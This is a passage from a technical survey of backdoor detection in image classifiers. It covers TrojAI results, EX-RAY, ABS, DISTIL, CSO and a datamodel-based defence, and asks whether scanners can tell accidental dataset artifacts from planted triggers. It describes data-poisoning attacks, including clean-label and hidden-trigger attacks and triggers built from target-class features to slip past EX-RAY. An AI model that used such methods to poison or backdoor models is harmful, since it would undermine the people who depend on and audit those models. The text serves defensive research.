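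The gap may also be smaller for models trained on photographs. Tao and colleagues' small ImageNet patch from the first section had a success rate of 94%. The TrojAI models had an easier task, sorting artificial signs into far fewer classes, and many had defences against adversarial examples.

### Shortcuts in satellite pictures

In a separate TrojAI experiment, Reese and colleagues looked for shortcuts learned from the training data, such as classifying a place as a schoolyard because it has a soccer field. They adapted a vision transformer to Functional Map of the World, a dataset of more than a million satellite pictures in about 60 categories. The model classified 67% of pictures correctly. They then tested whether its errors depended on cloud cover, month, hour or longitude.

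For each category, they split the pictures into two groups, such as those taken between 8:00 and 9:00 and all the others, and calculated

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where *p* and *p′* are the error rates in the two groups, *n* and *n′* are the numbers of pictures, and *p\** is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the model gets 20% of 500 pictures wrong in one group and 40% of 4,500 in the other. The overall error rate is 38%, and *z* is about −8.7, far beyond what chance would normally produce.

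For military facilities, the strongest time-of-day result was a *z* of −14.3, for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00. The strongest position result was a *z* of −15.5, for a band of map zones from 30° to 60° east, where the model made fewer errors. The researchers chose the most extreme of many possible splits, which exaggerates the scores, but scores this large would be hard to explain by that alone.

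They are harder to interpret as shortcuts. A large *z* means that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but the difference may still be small. With ten times as many pictures and the same error rates, the example above would give −27.6. The method also assumes that the properties are independent, and here they may not be. If the dataset records hours in universal time, 8:00 is late morning in those map zones, when many imaging satellites pass overhead. The two results could then come largely from the same pictures.

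Nobody can paste a time of day or a longitude onto an image, so these properties aren't triggers in the sense used here. They could still lead a researcher to a visible feature, such as shadow length. Reese and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory and leave its comparison with the detectors' false positives to future work.

### Were 40% of round 2's clean models suspicious, or 3%?

EX-RAY reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models from TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from injected ones, whereas the final report counts only two of 72 as widely misjudged.

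The figures refer to different sets of models. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the round had 1,104 training models, half of them poisoned, which leaves the 552 clean ones. The 72 come from a separate test set of 144 models. NIST generated both sets in the same way, so the choice of set can't explain much of the difference. If the same measure had misjudged 40% of those 72, that would have been about 29 models.

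The two teams counted different things, which matters more. A clean model can have a suspicious trigger without fooling half the detectors. The final report's count also left out the weakest submissions and used each remaining team's best one. By the time they made those submissions, the teams could have improved their detectors and added filters for false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that most teams in the round had an AUROC below 0.80, so individual detectors could still make many errors that the final report's count leaves out.

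The settings of a single scanner can make an even larger difference. The injected polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow large triggers to find them all. When Liu and colleagues set the maximum trigger size for ABS to 3,200 pixels, or about 6% of the picture, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. It flagged far fewer with smaller limits. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scanner's settings and how many poisoned models it would miss with stricter ones.

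One of these false alarms occurred because clean model 123 had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The trigger the scanner recovered resembled that symbol, which the model had correctly learned to use to tell the signs apart.

Few of the other false positives have an identified cause, and hardly any have been traced to a recognisable artifact in the training pictures. TrojAI's image rounds were unlikely to produce such cases. NIST placed artificial signs on road scenes, and Liu and colleagues describe the choice of background as random, so a seller's watermark or a typical landscape had little chance of becoming associated with one class, as happens in pictures from the web. We therefore can't use the programme's rates to estimate how often a mark like the carton writing would make a scanner flag a clean model as poisoned.

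## Can a scanner tell a learned shortcut from a planted trigger?

Trigger inversion can find a pattern that makes a classifier assign images to a particular class, but another test is needed to tell whether someone planted the pattern. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse use the trigger's size, which proved unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore developed EX-RAY, which instead compares the features behind a trigger.

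### Why size is not enough

The junco patch from the first section covers 625 pixels, or a little over 1% of a standard ImageNet picture. That is about the same share as Wang and colleagues' injected squares, although the junco patch came from a clean model. The similarity of the two birds can't fully explain why such a small patch works, because Tao and colleagues' even smaller patch worked on pictures of all kinds.

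Injected triggers can also be large. In a *hidden-trigger attack*, the attacker keeps the trigger out of the training pictures and instead makes faint changes to pictures of the target class, so that the network's internal values for them resemble those for source pictures with the trigger. Liu and colleagues report that this attack needs a patch of 60 by 60 pixels to work well on ImageNet. That is nearly six times the area of the junco patch, so any size limit high enough to catch the attack would also catch the junco patch.

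The scanner ABS stimulates individual neurons to find out which classes they favour, then searches for a patch that makes the model classify images from a source class as one of those classes. The user sets the maximum patch size. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS caught 254 of the 276 models in TrojAI's second round that had polygon triggers, but it also flagged 218 of the 552 clean models. Raising the limit to 3,200 pixels, as described in the previous section, roughly doubled the false alarms.

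The number of clean pictures also matters. The organisers supplied 10 to 20 with each model in rounds 2 and 3, but only two to five in round 4. In that round, ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models at a limit of 1,200 pixels. With only three pictures, a search can easily find a patch that happens to work on all of them.

### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY needs another scanner to find the trigger first. It then checks whether the trigger works through the same internal features that normally distinguish the source class from the target class. If so, as with a junco's beak, EX-RAY labels the trigger natural; otherwise, injected.

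The method divides the network into two parts. The first part, *g*, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second, *h*, turns the features into an answer. A mask *M* has one number for each feature, where 1 means "exchange this feature between the two pictures" and 0 means "leave it alone". Values in between mix the two. For a source picture *x_s* and a target picture *x_t*, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask that meets both of these conditions:

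h(M · g(x_s) + (1 − M) · g(x_t)) = source class

h((1 − M) · g(x_s) + M · g(x_t)) = target class

In other words, whichever picture supplies the masked features determines the answer, even though the other picture supplies everything else.

The search starts with a mask of all ones. This always works if the network classifies both pictures correctly, because exchanging every feature is the same as exchanging the pictures. An optimiser then shrinks the mask by minimising

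sum(M) + w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂

where *e₁* and *e₂* measure how badly the mask fails each condition. Their weights are large while a condition fails and small once it holds, so the optimiser restores the conditions first and then goes back to shrinking the mask. Ten pictures of each class would give 100 possible pairs. To save time, EX-RAY pairs them at random, so each picture appears once.

EX-RAY computes two masks in this way. M₁ separates ordinary source pictures from ordinary target pictures. M₂ separates source pictures without the trigger from the same pictures with it. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

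sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side measures the overlap between the masks, and the right side is a fraction β, normally 0.8, of the smaller mask.

Two masks can also have the same effect using different features, especially when there are few images. EX-RAY therefore tries each mask in the other's place. If both masks still swap the model's answers with more than 80% accuracy in each direction, it classifies the trigger as natural, even if the masks overlap little. It reports the model as clean only if it classifies every trigger it examined as natural.

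### An example with five features

Suppose a network adds up five feature values and answers "lighthouse" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker has trained the network to answer "lighthouse" whenever a picture has a certain logo.

| Feature | Lighthouse | Dog | Dog with a patch showing a tower | Dog with the logo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tower | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
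| Fur | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **−3** | **1** | **2** |

Exchanging only the tower feature between the lighthouse and the dog raises the dog's total to 1, so the network classifies the dog as "lighthouse". But the lighthouse's total falls only to 2, so its classification doesn't change. Exchanging both tower and fur changes both classifications, with the dog's total rising to 5 and the lighthouse's falling to −2. No smaller exchange does this, so M₁ contains tower and fur and has size 2.

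For the tower patch, M₂ contains only the tower feature. Its overlap with M₁ is 1 and the smaller mask has size 1, so the overlap exceeds the 0.8 threshold and the trigger counts as natural. For the logo, M₂ contains only the logo feature. It doesn't overlap with M₁, and neither mask can substitute for the other, so the trigger counts as injected.

The example also shows why EX-RAY requires both conditions. If the only requirement were that the dog be classified as a lighthouse, exchanging either the tower or the fur alone would be enough. M₁ might then contain only the tower. A patch that hid the dog's fur would give an M₂ containing only fur, so EX-RAY would find no overlap and wrongly report an attack. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a clean model from round 3, where the masks shared only one feature when computed with one condition but many when computed with both.

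### How well did it work?

The table shows how many models ABS reported as backdoored, with and without EX-RAY. Each round had both polygon and photo-filter triggers. ABS searches for the two types separately, so the same clean models appear twice.

| Models | Backdoored: ABS | Backdoored: with EX-RAY | Clean: ABS | Clean: with EX-RAY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 19 of 552 |
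| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

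For round 2's polygons, EX-RAY removed 199 of 218 false alarms but also dismissed 56 real backdoors. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose someone scans 10,000 downloaded models, 100 of which have a backdoor. At these rates, ABS alone would catch 92 and raise about 3,900 false alarms. With EX-RAY, it would catch 72 and raise about 340. That is a large improvement, but more than four in five alarms would still be false.

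The TrojAI leaderboard is a stricter test, because the organisers ran the detectors on models whose status the teams didn't know. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55, little better than guessing, to 0.90 in round 4. EX-RAY also helped Neural Cleanse in round 2, cutting the number of clean models wrongly flagged from 332 to 73 of 552, though the number of backdoored models caught fell from 180 to 127 of 252.

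Liu and colleagues compared EX-RAY with eight alternatives. The simplest measures the distance between the network's internal values for target pictures and for source pictures with the trigger. This distance should be small for a natural trigger, but it was 0.74 in one clean model and 0.59 in a backdoored one. Other alternatives first use an attribution method to choose the most important features. With one such method, DeepLIFT, the distances were 0.21 in the clean model and 0.22 in the backdoored one, too close to tell the models apart. This is probably because a feature can matter for recognising a traffic sign without distinguishing it from another sign, for example if both are blue octagons.

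EX-RAY had the highest overall accuracy in all six TrojAI comparisons, but sometimes by a small margin. For round 2's filters, it scored 87.4% and DeepLIFT scored 86.9%. For round 2's polygons, DeepLIFT raised fewer false alarms than EX-RAY (11 versus 19) but caught fewer backdoored models (152 versus 198).

The perfect ImageNet result doesn't show that comparing masks was necessary, because three of the alternatives, including the simple distance, had the same score. The test also included only 17 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 16% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The score also depended on the size limit. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 4,000 pixels to look for hidden-trigger attacks, ABS flagged 16 of the 17 clean ImageNet models. EX-RAY reduced this to three and missed one of six backdoored models. One of the triggers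 it correctly dismissed, for the class "jeans", looked like a pair of jeans.

### When the features overlap

EX-RAY can mislabel triggers even when the mask search works as intended. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the source and target signs differed mainly in border color, one red and one white, and the injected trigger was a red polygon. The trigger worked through some of the same features as the border, so EX-RAY labeled it natural. In a clean model, two signs looked so alike that almost any small disturbance made the model classify one as the other. The trigger that ABS found resembled neither sign's symbol, and EX-RAY labeled it injected.

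An attacker could create such an overlap on purpose. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), the published version of the EX-RAY study. They used pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog", poisoned ten models with each of four triggers, and compared them with 20 clean models.

| Trigger size, in pixels | Share of the picture | Success on clean models | Backdoored models caught |
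|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 8% | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 12% | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 16% | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 70% | 5 of 10 |

EX-RAY missed the attack more often as the piece of dog used as the trigger got larger. Liu and colleagues doubt that the largest trigger is a meaningful attack, since it already changes 70% of predictions on unpoisoned models. That is a fair point about the harm, but EX-RAY still failed to detect the tampering in half of the models poisoned with that trigger.

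In another attack, Liu and colleagues trained a model so that its internal values for pictures with the trigger resembled those for target pictures. At the highest setting that still produced a usable comparison, they could catch the backdoored model only by also wrongly flagging 13 of 20 clean models. The clean models were the same throughout, so the researchers presumably had to make the test stricter to keep catching the attack. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89% to 82%.

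### What would EX-RAY do with a watermark?

None of these experiments involved a known dataset artifact. The following predictions come from the algorithm and have not been tested.

EX-RAY uses a small set of clean pictures to learn what normally separates two classes, so it can recognise an artifact as part of the target class only if the artifact appears in that set. In the five-feature example, suppose nobody attacked the network and it learned the logo from an agency's watermark on some of the lighthouse photographs. If none of the sample pictures has the watermark, M₁ still contains only tower and fur, and EX-RAY classifies the logo as injected, as it did when there was an attacker.

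Suppose the sample also includes one lighthouse with the logo, whose total is 11. Exchanging tower and fur with the dog lowers this only to 3, so the network still classifies the image as a lighthouse. The mask has to include the logo as well, which brings the total down to −2. M₁ now contains tower, fur and logo, M₂ still contains only the logo, and the overlap is complete. EX-RAY therefore classifies the trigger as natural, even though the network and the trigger are the same as before.

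If an artifact is on a share *p* of the target class, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pictures all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the shares from earlier sections and to a rarer mark.

| Artifact | Share of class | Missed by 2 pictures | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing on cartons | 42% | 34% | 7% | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| Tag on horses | 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
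| Watermark on Granny Smith apples | 7% | 86% | 70% | 48% | 23% |
| A rarer watermark | 2% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A ten-picture sample for EX-RAY would usually include the horse tag but miss the rarer mark. EX-RAY would need about 150 pictures to have a 95% chance of including a mark that appears on 2% of the class.

These figures assume that the sample comes from the same collection as the training data. This can be false for the cartons, because none of ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of cartons has the writing. Someone who took the clean pictures from the validation set could use all 50 and still give EX-RAY no evidence that the writing belongs with cartons.

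Even when the sample contains the mark, the mask may not include it. If the mark is weak, the classifier stops answering "lighthouse" once tower and fur are swapped, so the mask doesn't need to cover the mark. If the mark is strong, an exact solution must include it, but the optimiser only approximates that solution and may return a mask that leaves out the mark and fails on one picture in ten.

EX-RAY may also never examine the artifact, because it only checks triggers that another scanner finds. The carton writing raised a ResNet-50's average carton probability by less than eight percentage points, so a search for a patch that changes the classification of every picture would probably find something stronger. An artifact is most likely to reach EX-RAY if it works nearly as well as an injected trigger, like the colours that some of Anders and colleagues' digit networks learned.

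A scanner could also mistake a planted trigger for a natural feature. An attacker could choose a feature that many target pictures already have, such as the water around boats, and poison the data to strengthen its effect. M₁ would probably contain the water features, so a trigger made of water could pass as natural. The agency's logo would also pass if it were common enough to appear in the sample.

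EX-RAY tests whether a trigger resembles the differences between two sets of sample pictures. This is a reasonable way to infer where the trigger came from if attackers choose patterns that are foreign to the target class. It works less well for artifacts, which are unrelated to what the class means but appear in some of its pictures. A "natural" label also doesn't mean that the model is sound. Labeling the horse tag natural would be correct, since nobody attacked the model, but it would also dismiss an alarm about a real fault.

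### Do later methods avoid the problem?

Later methods also try to separate a class's ordinary features from the trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start with the ordinary features because a defender has clean pictures but no examples of the trigger. They look for

the m that minimises loss(h(m · g(x)), y) − loss(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y)

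where *y* is the correct label of the clean picture *x*. The features that *m* selects should be enough for the right answer, and the remaining ones should give a wrong answer. A second network then learns to alter pictures so that the selected features stay the same and the remaining ones change as much as possible. Its alterations should reproduce the trigger. This avoids a separate search for every class.

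*BAN* (2024) points out a weakness in the first step. Nothing limits the size of *m*, and a larger mask improves both terms. If *m* is 1 everywhere, the network classifies well using all its features and poorly using the leftover set, which is empty and so has no features to search for the trigger. *BAN* replaces this step with its own version.

Xu and colleagues designed their method to remove backdoors from a model that someone already suspects, so it doesn't test whether the model is clean. It also depends on a few clean pictures. If a logo appears in none of them, its feature doesn't help classify them correctly, so it could easily end up in the remaining set with any injected trigger.

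*DISTIL* avoids the sample when it looks for the trigger. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, use a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, they steer the picture towards the target class and away from the source class, according to the model under test. They also add random noise, to discourage fragile patterns that only work pixel by pixel. They then add the generated picture to source pictures and calculate

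score = average of (probability of target class − probability of source class)

The model's score is the highest score for any pair of its classes, and a high value suggests a backdoor. On average, *DISTIL* correctly classified about 81% of TrojAI's image classifiers as clean or backdoored, although K-Arm, an older scanner, did better in three of the six rounds.

Mirzaei and colleagues state the assumption behind the score, which is that clean models can learn natural shortcuts but are far less sensitive to them than a backdoored model is to its trigger. The evidence from earlier sections supports this for some artifacts but not others. The carton writing was too weak to give the ResNet-50 a score above roughly 0.08. But if *DISTIL* recovered the colours that misled half of the digit networks, it would probably give those clean networks a high score.

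*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a similar cause of false positives. Some classes have such strong or distinctive features that they produce unusual results even in a clean model. The paper's method, CSO, suppresses a class's own features while it searches for a trigger. In the five-feature example, it would steer the search away from towers and stripes. An injected logo would still work as a trigger, while a class with no backdoor should have little left to produce a strong result.

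*CSO-LLM* (2026), which extends the idea to language models, reports that this suppression sharply reduced the scores of classes that no attacker had targeted, in both clean and poisoned models. It also worked against triggers that contained features of the target class, which the study calls somewhat surprising. This is encouraging after EX-RAY's failures with the pieces of dog, although the tests were different. The search should avoid an accidental watermark if CSO counts it among the class's own features, but otherwise the watermark can remain as a trigger.

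Another approach checks individual pictures once a model is in use. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) divides each picture into regions, replaces one at a time with plausible surroundings, and flags the region if the model's answer changes. Because removing part of the object can also change the answer, the method skips large regions, which are more likely to show the main object or the background.

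The horse tag would probably pass this filter because it is small. Removing it made the Fisher vector model miss a horse, so the method would treat the tag as a suspected trigger and paint over it. Painting over it would help with a picture of a car stamped with the tag, but would turn a right answer into a wrong one on a genuine horse picture. The filter could also miss a shortcut that fills most of the picture, such as the background of an insect photo.

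As of early December 2026, none of these methods appears to have a published test on a known dataset artifact. *DISTIL*'s main evaluation used models with injected triggers and ordinary clean models, but didn't check which shortcuts the clean ones had learned. EX-RAY's 17 clean ImageNet models may well have learned the carton writing as a shortcut, but Liu and colleagues didn't look for it. General false positive rates don't show how a scanner handles artifacts, because the scanner might correctly dismiss a junco's beak and still report a watermark as an attack. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a related difficulty, noting that existing methods often struggle to distinguish errors caused by a trigger from those caused by a model's own uncertainty.

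A direct test would not be hard to set up, since Clark and colleagues have already controlled how often a logo appeared on images of cats and dogs. Researchers could train models with the logo on 2%, 7%, 20% or 40% of one class, measure how strongly each model responds to it, and run each scanner with and without the logo in its clean samples. Comparing the verdicts would show how much each scanner depends on the choice of samples.

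## Is there a difference for any detector to find?

EX-RAY's result for the lighthouse logo changed depending on which clean pictures it received, although the network and the trigger stayed the same. A better scanner might depend less on its sample, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the problem isn't specific to any one method. In their view, an injected trigger is just another feature of the training data, so any general search for backdoors has to start with an assumption about what sets them apart from other features.

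### The cats in hats

Many defences treat poisoned pictures as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies datasets where most values come from a known kind of distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. Its guarantees depend on knowing the shape of that distribution. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, for example, so a recorded height of four metres must be an error. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so we can't calculate how unusual a genuine one can be.

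To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-rendered hats onto varying numbers of ImageNet's cat pictures. They left the labels unchanged, and every label was still correct because the pictures still showed cats. When they added a hat to pictures of other classes, the trained models' predictions shifted towards "cat".

Someone could collect a similar dataset innocently, perhaps from a website where people post pictures of their cats in costumes. The hat would then be a dataset artifact instead of an injected trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues ask whether a detector should flag such pictures. They make the same point with tennis ball and antler examples that involve no tampering.

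A person looking for pasted objects could probably find many of the hats in the experiment, although the researchers call the pictures at least somewhat realistic and the dataset entirely plausible. They suggest that more careful editing or an image generator could make the hats more convincing. So the argument depends on a convincing forgery being possible, which is plausible but goes a little beyond what they built.

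### What existing defences assume

If a trigger can be any feature, a defence has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions and describe how each can fail.

**Poisoned pictures look different inside the network.** If an attacker labels stamped pictures of dogs as "lighthouse", the network's internal features for that class may form two clusters, one for lighthouses and one for dogs. Several defences look for the smaller cluster and remove it. An attacker who knows this can design the poisoned pictures to blend in with the others. Clusters can also form when nobody has attacked the dataset, as they did in the heatmaps for the horse tag.

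Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can cover much more of the picture without looking suspicious.

A defence can look for training pictures that don't improve accuracy on the rest, such as a dog labelled "lighthouse". This fails against clean-label attacks, where the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, because a stamped lighthouse still helps the network learn to recognise lighthouses. Such attacks remain hard to stop. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that didn't reduce accuracy on clean pictures. None of the 19 defences tested could consistently remove it without making the model much less useful.

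**Clean features have plenty of examples.** If every important feature appears in more pictures than an attacker can alter, the defender can divide the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "dog" and 30 vote "lighthouse". Each altered picture is in only one part, so an attacker who alters 19 pictures can change at most 19 votes, and "dog" still wins 51 to 49. This guarantee holds for any trigger. But each model trains on only a hundredth of the data, which is too little to learn many of the rarer useful features. Khaddaj and colleagues say that such defences can therefore keep competitive accuracy only if they are designed to withstand a small number of poisoned pictures. The vote offers no guarantee against the lighthouse logo, because 200 pictures have it.

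### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a *feature* as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as having a logo. Its *support* is the set of training pictures that have it, which for the lighthouse logo is 200 pictures.

They then consider what happens when a model trains on exactly *k* pictures from the support. The *output function* is

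g(k) = average margin on other pictures from the support

where the margin is the score of the class on the label minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means that the model agrees with the label. The *strength* of the feature is the effect of one more picture:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose an attacker adds a red square to some pictures of dogs and labels them "lighthouse". The table compares the square with blue sky, which appears in many correctly labelled pictures. The numbers are invented, and a real trigger usually needs more examples.

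| Pictures with the feature, *k* | Red square, g(k) | Red square, s(k) | Blue sky, g(k) | Blue sky, s(k) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

With no red squares in the training data, the model classifies pictures of dogs stamped with a red square as dogs, so the margin for "lighthouse" is −4. After training on three examples with red squares, it classifies the stamped dogs as lighthouses. Blue sky makes little difference because the model can already recognise the objects in the pictures that contain it.

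The strength of the red square falls to zero at *k* = 4, even though the trigger now works. Strength measures how much the model would gain from another example, so a feature the model has fully learned has zero strength.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of pictures. They defend this by pointing out that a successful attack has to raise g(k) from a low value to a high one, so s(k) must be large for some k in between. They add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

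This is a sensible way to look for dangerous features, but it tests which feature has the most influence rather than whether someone tampered with the data. The first part of the defence also has a gap, because a strength that is large at some value of *k* may not be large at the value the defender tests.

### Finding strong features with datamodels

To calculate the strength of the red square directly, a defender would have to know which pictures have it. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this requirement by using *datamodels*, a method from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) for predicting how a network's output depends on its training pictures.

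The method starts by training many networks, each on a random part of the dataset. For one chosen picture, the researchers record every network's margin and which training pictures that network had. They then fit one weight per training picture so that

predicted margin = sum of the weights of the included training pictures

If a training picture has a weight of 0.3, including it raises the predicted margin on the chosen picture by 0.3. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at or near zero.

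A simple sum describes the training of a neural network surprisingly well. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. On new random halves, the margins predicted by the sum had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins averaged over repeated training runs.

Repeating the calculation for every training picture gives a large table of weights that shows how much each picture affects every other. The strength of a group is then approximately

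s ≈ average weight of the group's pictures on one another − average weight of the other pictures on the group

The second term is needed because the random parts are all the same size, so including one more picture from the group means leaving out one from outside it. If the red-square pictures have an average weight of 0.020 on one another and the other pictures have an average weight of 0.001 on them, the group's strength is 0.020 − 0.001 = 0.019.

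The defender still has to find the group. Trying every possible group would take far too long, and even a simplified version of the problem kept a commercial solver busy for several days. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore used an approximate search:

1. They started with a random group of a fixed size.
2. They swapped one picture in the group for one outside it, choosing the swap that increased the group's strength the most.
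3. They repeated this until no swap helped.
4. They ran the search from 1,000 random starting groups for each of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures.

The defence scores each picture by how often it ends up in the final groups, with smaller groups counting for more. It then removes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new model on the rest.

### Tests on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For each of eight attacks, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the poisoned dataset, which took about a day on 16 GPUs. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% for the second attack in the table.

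The table gives the share of test pictures with the trigger that the model still classified correctly, and the attack success rate. In the clean-label attacks with "altered" pictures, the researchers first made the pictures harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues had done.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Accuracy with trigger, before (%) | After (%) | Attack success, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
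| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9 | 85.1 | 87.9 | 0.8 |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9 | 83.1 | 96.4 | 1.4 |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6 | 84.1 | 50.5 | 1.2 |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7 | 83.7 | 99.2 | 2.3 |
| 5. Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 75.6 | 83.7 | 15.7 | 0.9 |
| 6. Clean-label, altered | 5% | 41.9 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 0.8 |
| 7. Clean-label, unaltered | 5% | 71.7 | 84.0 | 26.1 | 3.6 |
| 8. Clean-label, unaltered | 10% | 52.1 | 84.7 | 50.6 | 3.4 |

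After the removal, the trigger had little effect in any of the eight settings. The fifth and seventh attacks were already fairly weak, so they were weaker tests of the removal. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The defence stopped the first attack, but it removed 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures when only about 750 were poisoned. At least 4,250 of the removed pictures, or 85%, were clean, so removal is weak evidence that someone had altered a particular picture.

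The results for older defences fit the list of assumptions. Activation clustering, which looks for separate clusters in a network's internal features, left the success rates of the four dirty-label attacks almost unchanged. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned pictures doesn't help a network classify clean ones. It reduced the success rates of the first six attacks to below 1% but left the last two at 10% and 26%. The poisoned pictures in those two attacks were ordinary, correctly labelled examples with a trigger added, so they probably did help the network classify clean pictures.

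The strongest-feature assumption failed for the second attack. The dataset had about 2,500 poisoned pictures, so a random half contained about 1,250, which was enough for the networks to learn the trigger fully. Adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, as in the last row of the red-square example. The strength estimates separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of only 60.9, where random guessing would score 50.

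Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the dataset instead of half, which left about 750 poisoned pictures in each subset and raised the AUROC to 99.3. But they noticed the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A defender who didn't know this would have to try several subset sizes and would have no direct way to tell which result to trust.

### Would the method flag an accident?

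The calculation uses the training pictures, their labels and the training procedure, so it produces the same weights and scores whether the agency or an attacker put the logo on the same 200 lighthouse photographs. The clean-label tests suggest that it can also find such a mark in practice, since those triggers, like the logo, appeared only on correctly labelled pictures. It might miss a weak artifact, just as it might miss a weak attack.

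The method could also flag harmless pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed that the model quickly learns to recognise from a few pictures, which therefore form a strong feature. Removing them would make the model worse at recognising the breed without removing any shortcut.

On unpoisoned data, the search still returns groups, and the method still removes the highest-scoring 10% of pictures because it has no threshold below which a dataset counts as clean. All eight tests used poisoned data, so they don't show what the method would remove from an ordinary dataset. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) criticises the field more generally for evaluating almost all defences only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones.

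Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary data contains many influential groups. They estimate that for about half of CIFAR-10's test pictures, removing fewer than 250 well-chosen training pictures (0.5% of the training set) would make the model give a wrong answer. Depending on a small number of training pictures is therefore normal, but the result doesn't show that clean data contains features as strong as an injected trigger. These groups differ from one test picture to the next, while a trigger's supporting pictures affect every picture with the trigger.

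Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. They studied ordinary ImageNet using an approximation of datamodels that needed 100 networks instead of 100,000. For each of seven classes, they looked for the main difference in which training pictures the model relied on. In the class for tench, a kind of fish, this difference separated pictures with people from pictures without them. In the cauliflower class, it reflected colour and whether the cauliflower was cooked.

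No one deliberately planted the correlation between the fish and the people holding them. Jain and colleagues used a different search, so their result doesn't directly test the strongest-feature method. But it shows that the same kind of influence weights can reveal accidental correlations, so the method is useful for finding shortcuts but not for deciding who caused them.

### What the argument does and doesn't prove

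The narrow form of the central claim is hard to dispute. An accident and an attack can produce the same dataset and therefore the same model, as with the lighthouse logo. Any method that uses only the data or the model must then give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

This doesn't mean that accidents and attacks usually look alike. A detector can still be right most of the time if some datasets are much more likely to come from an attacker. The odds of an attack, after looking at the data, are

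odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that an attack produces this data / chance that an accident does)

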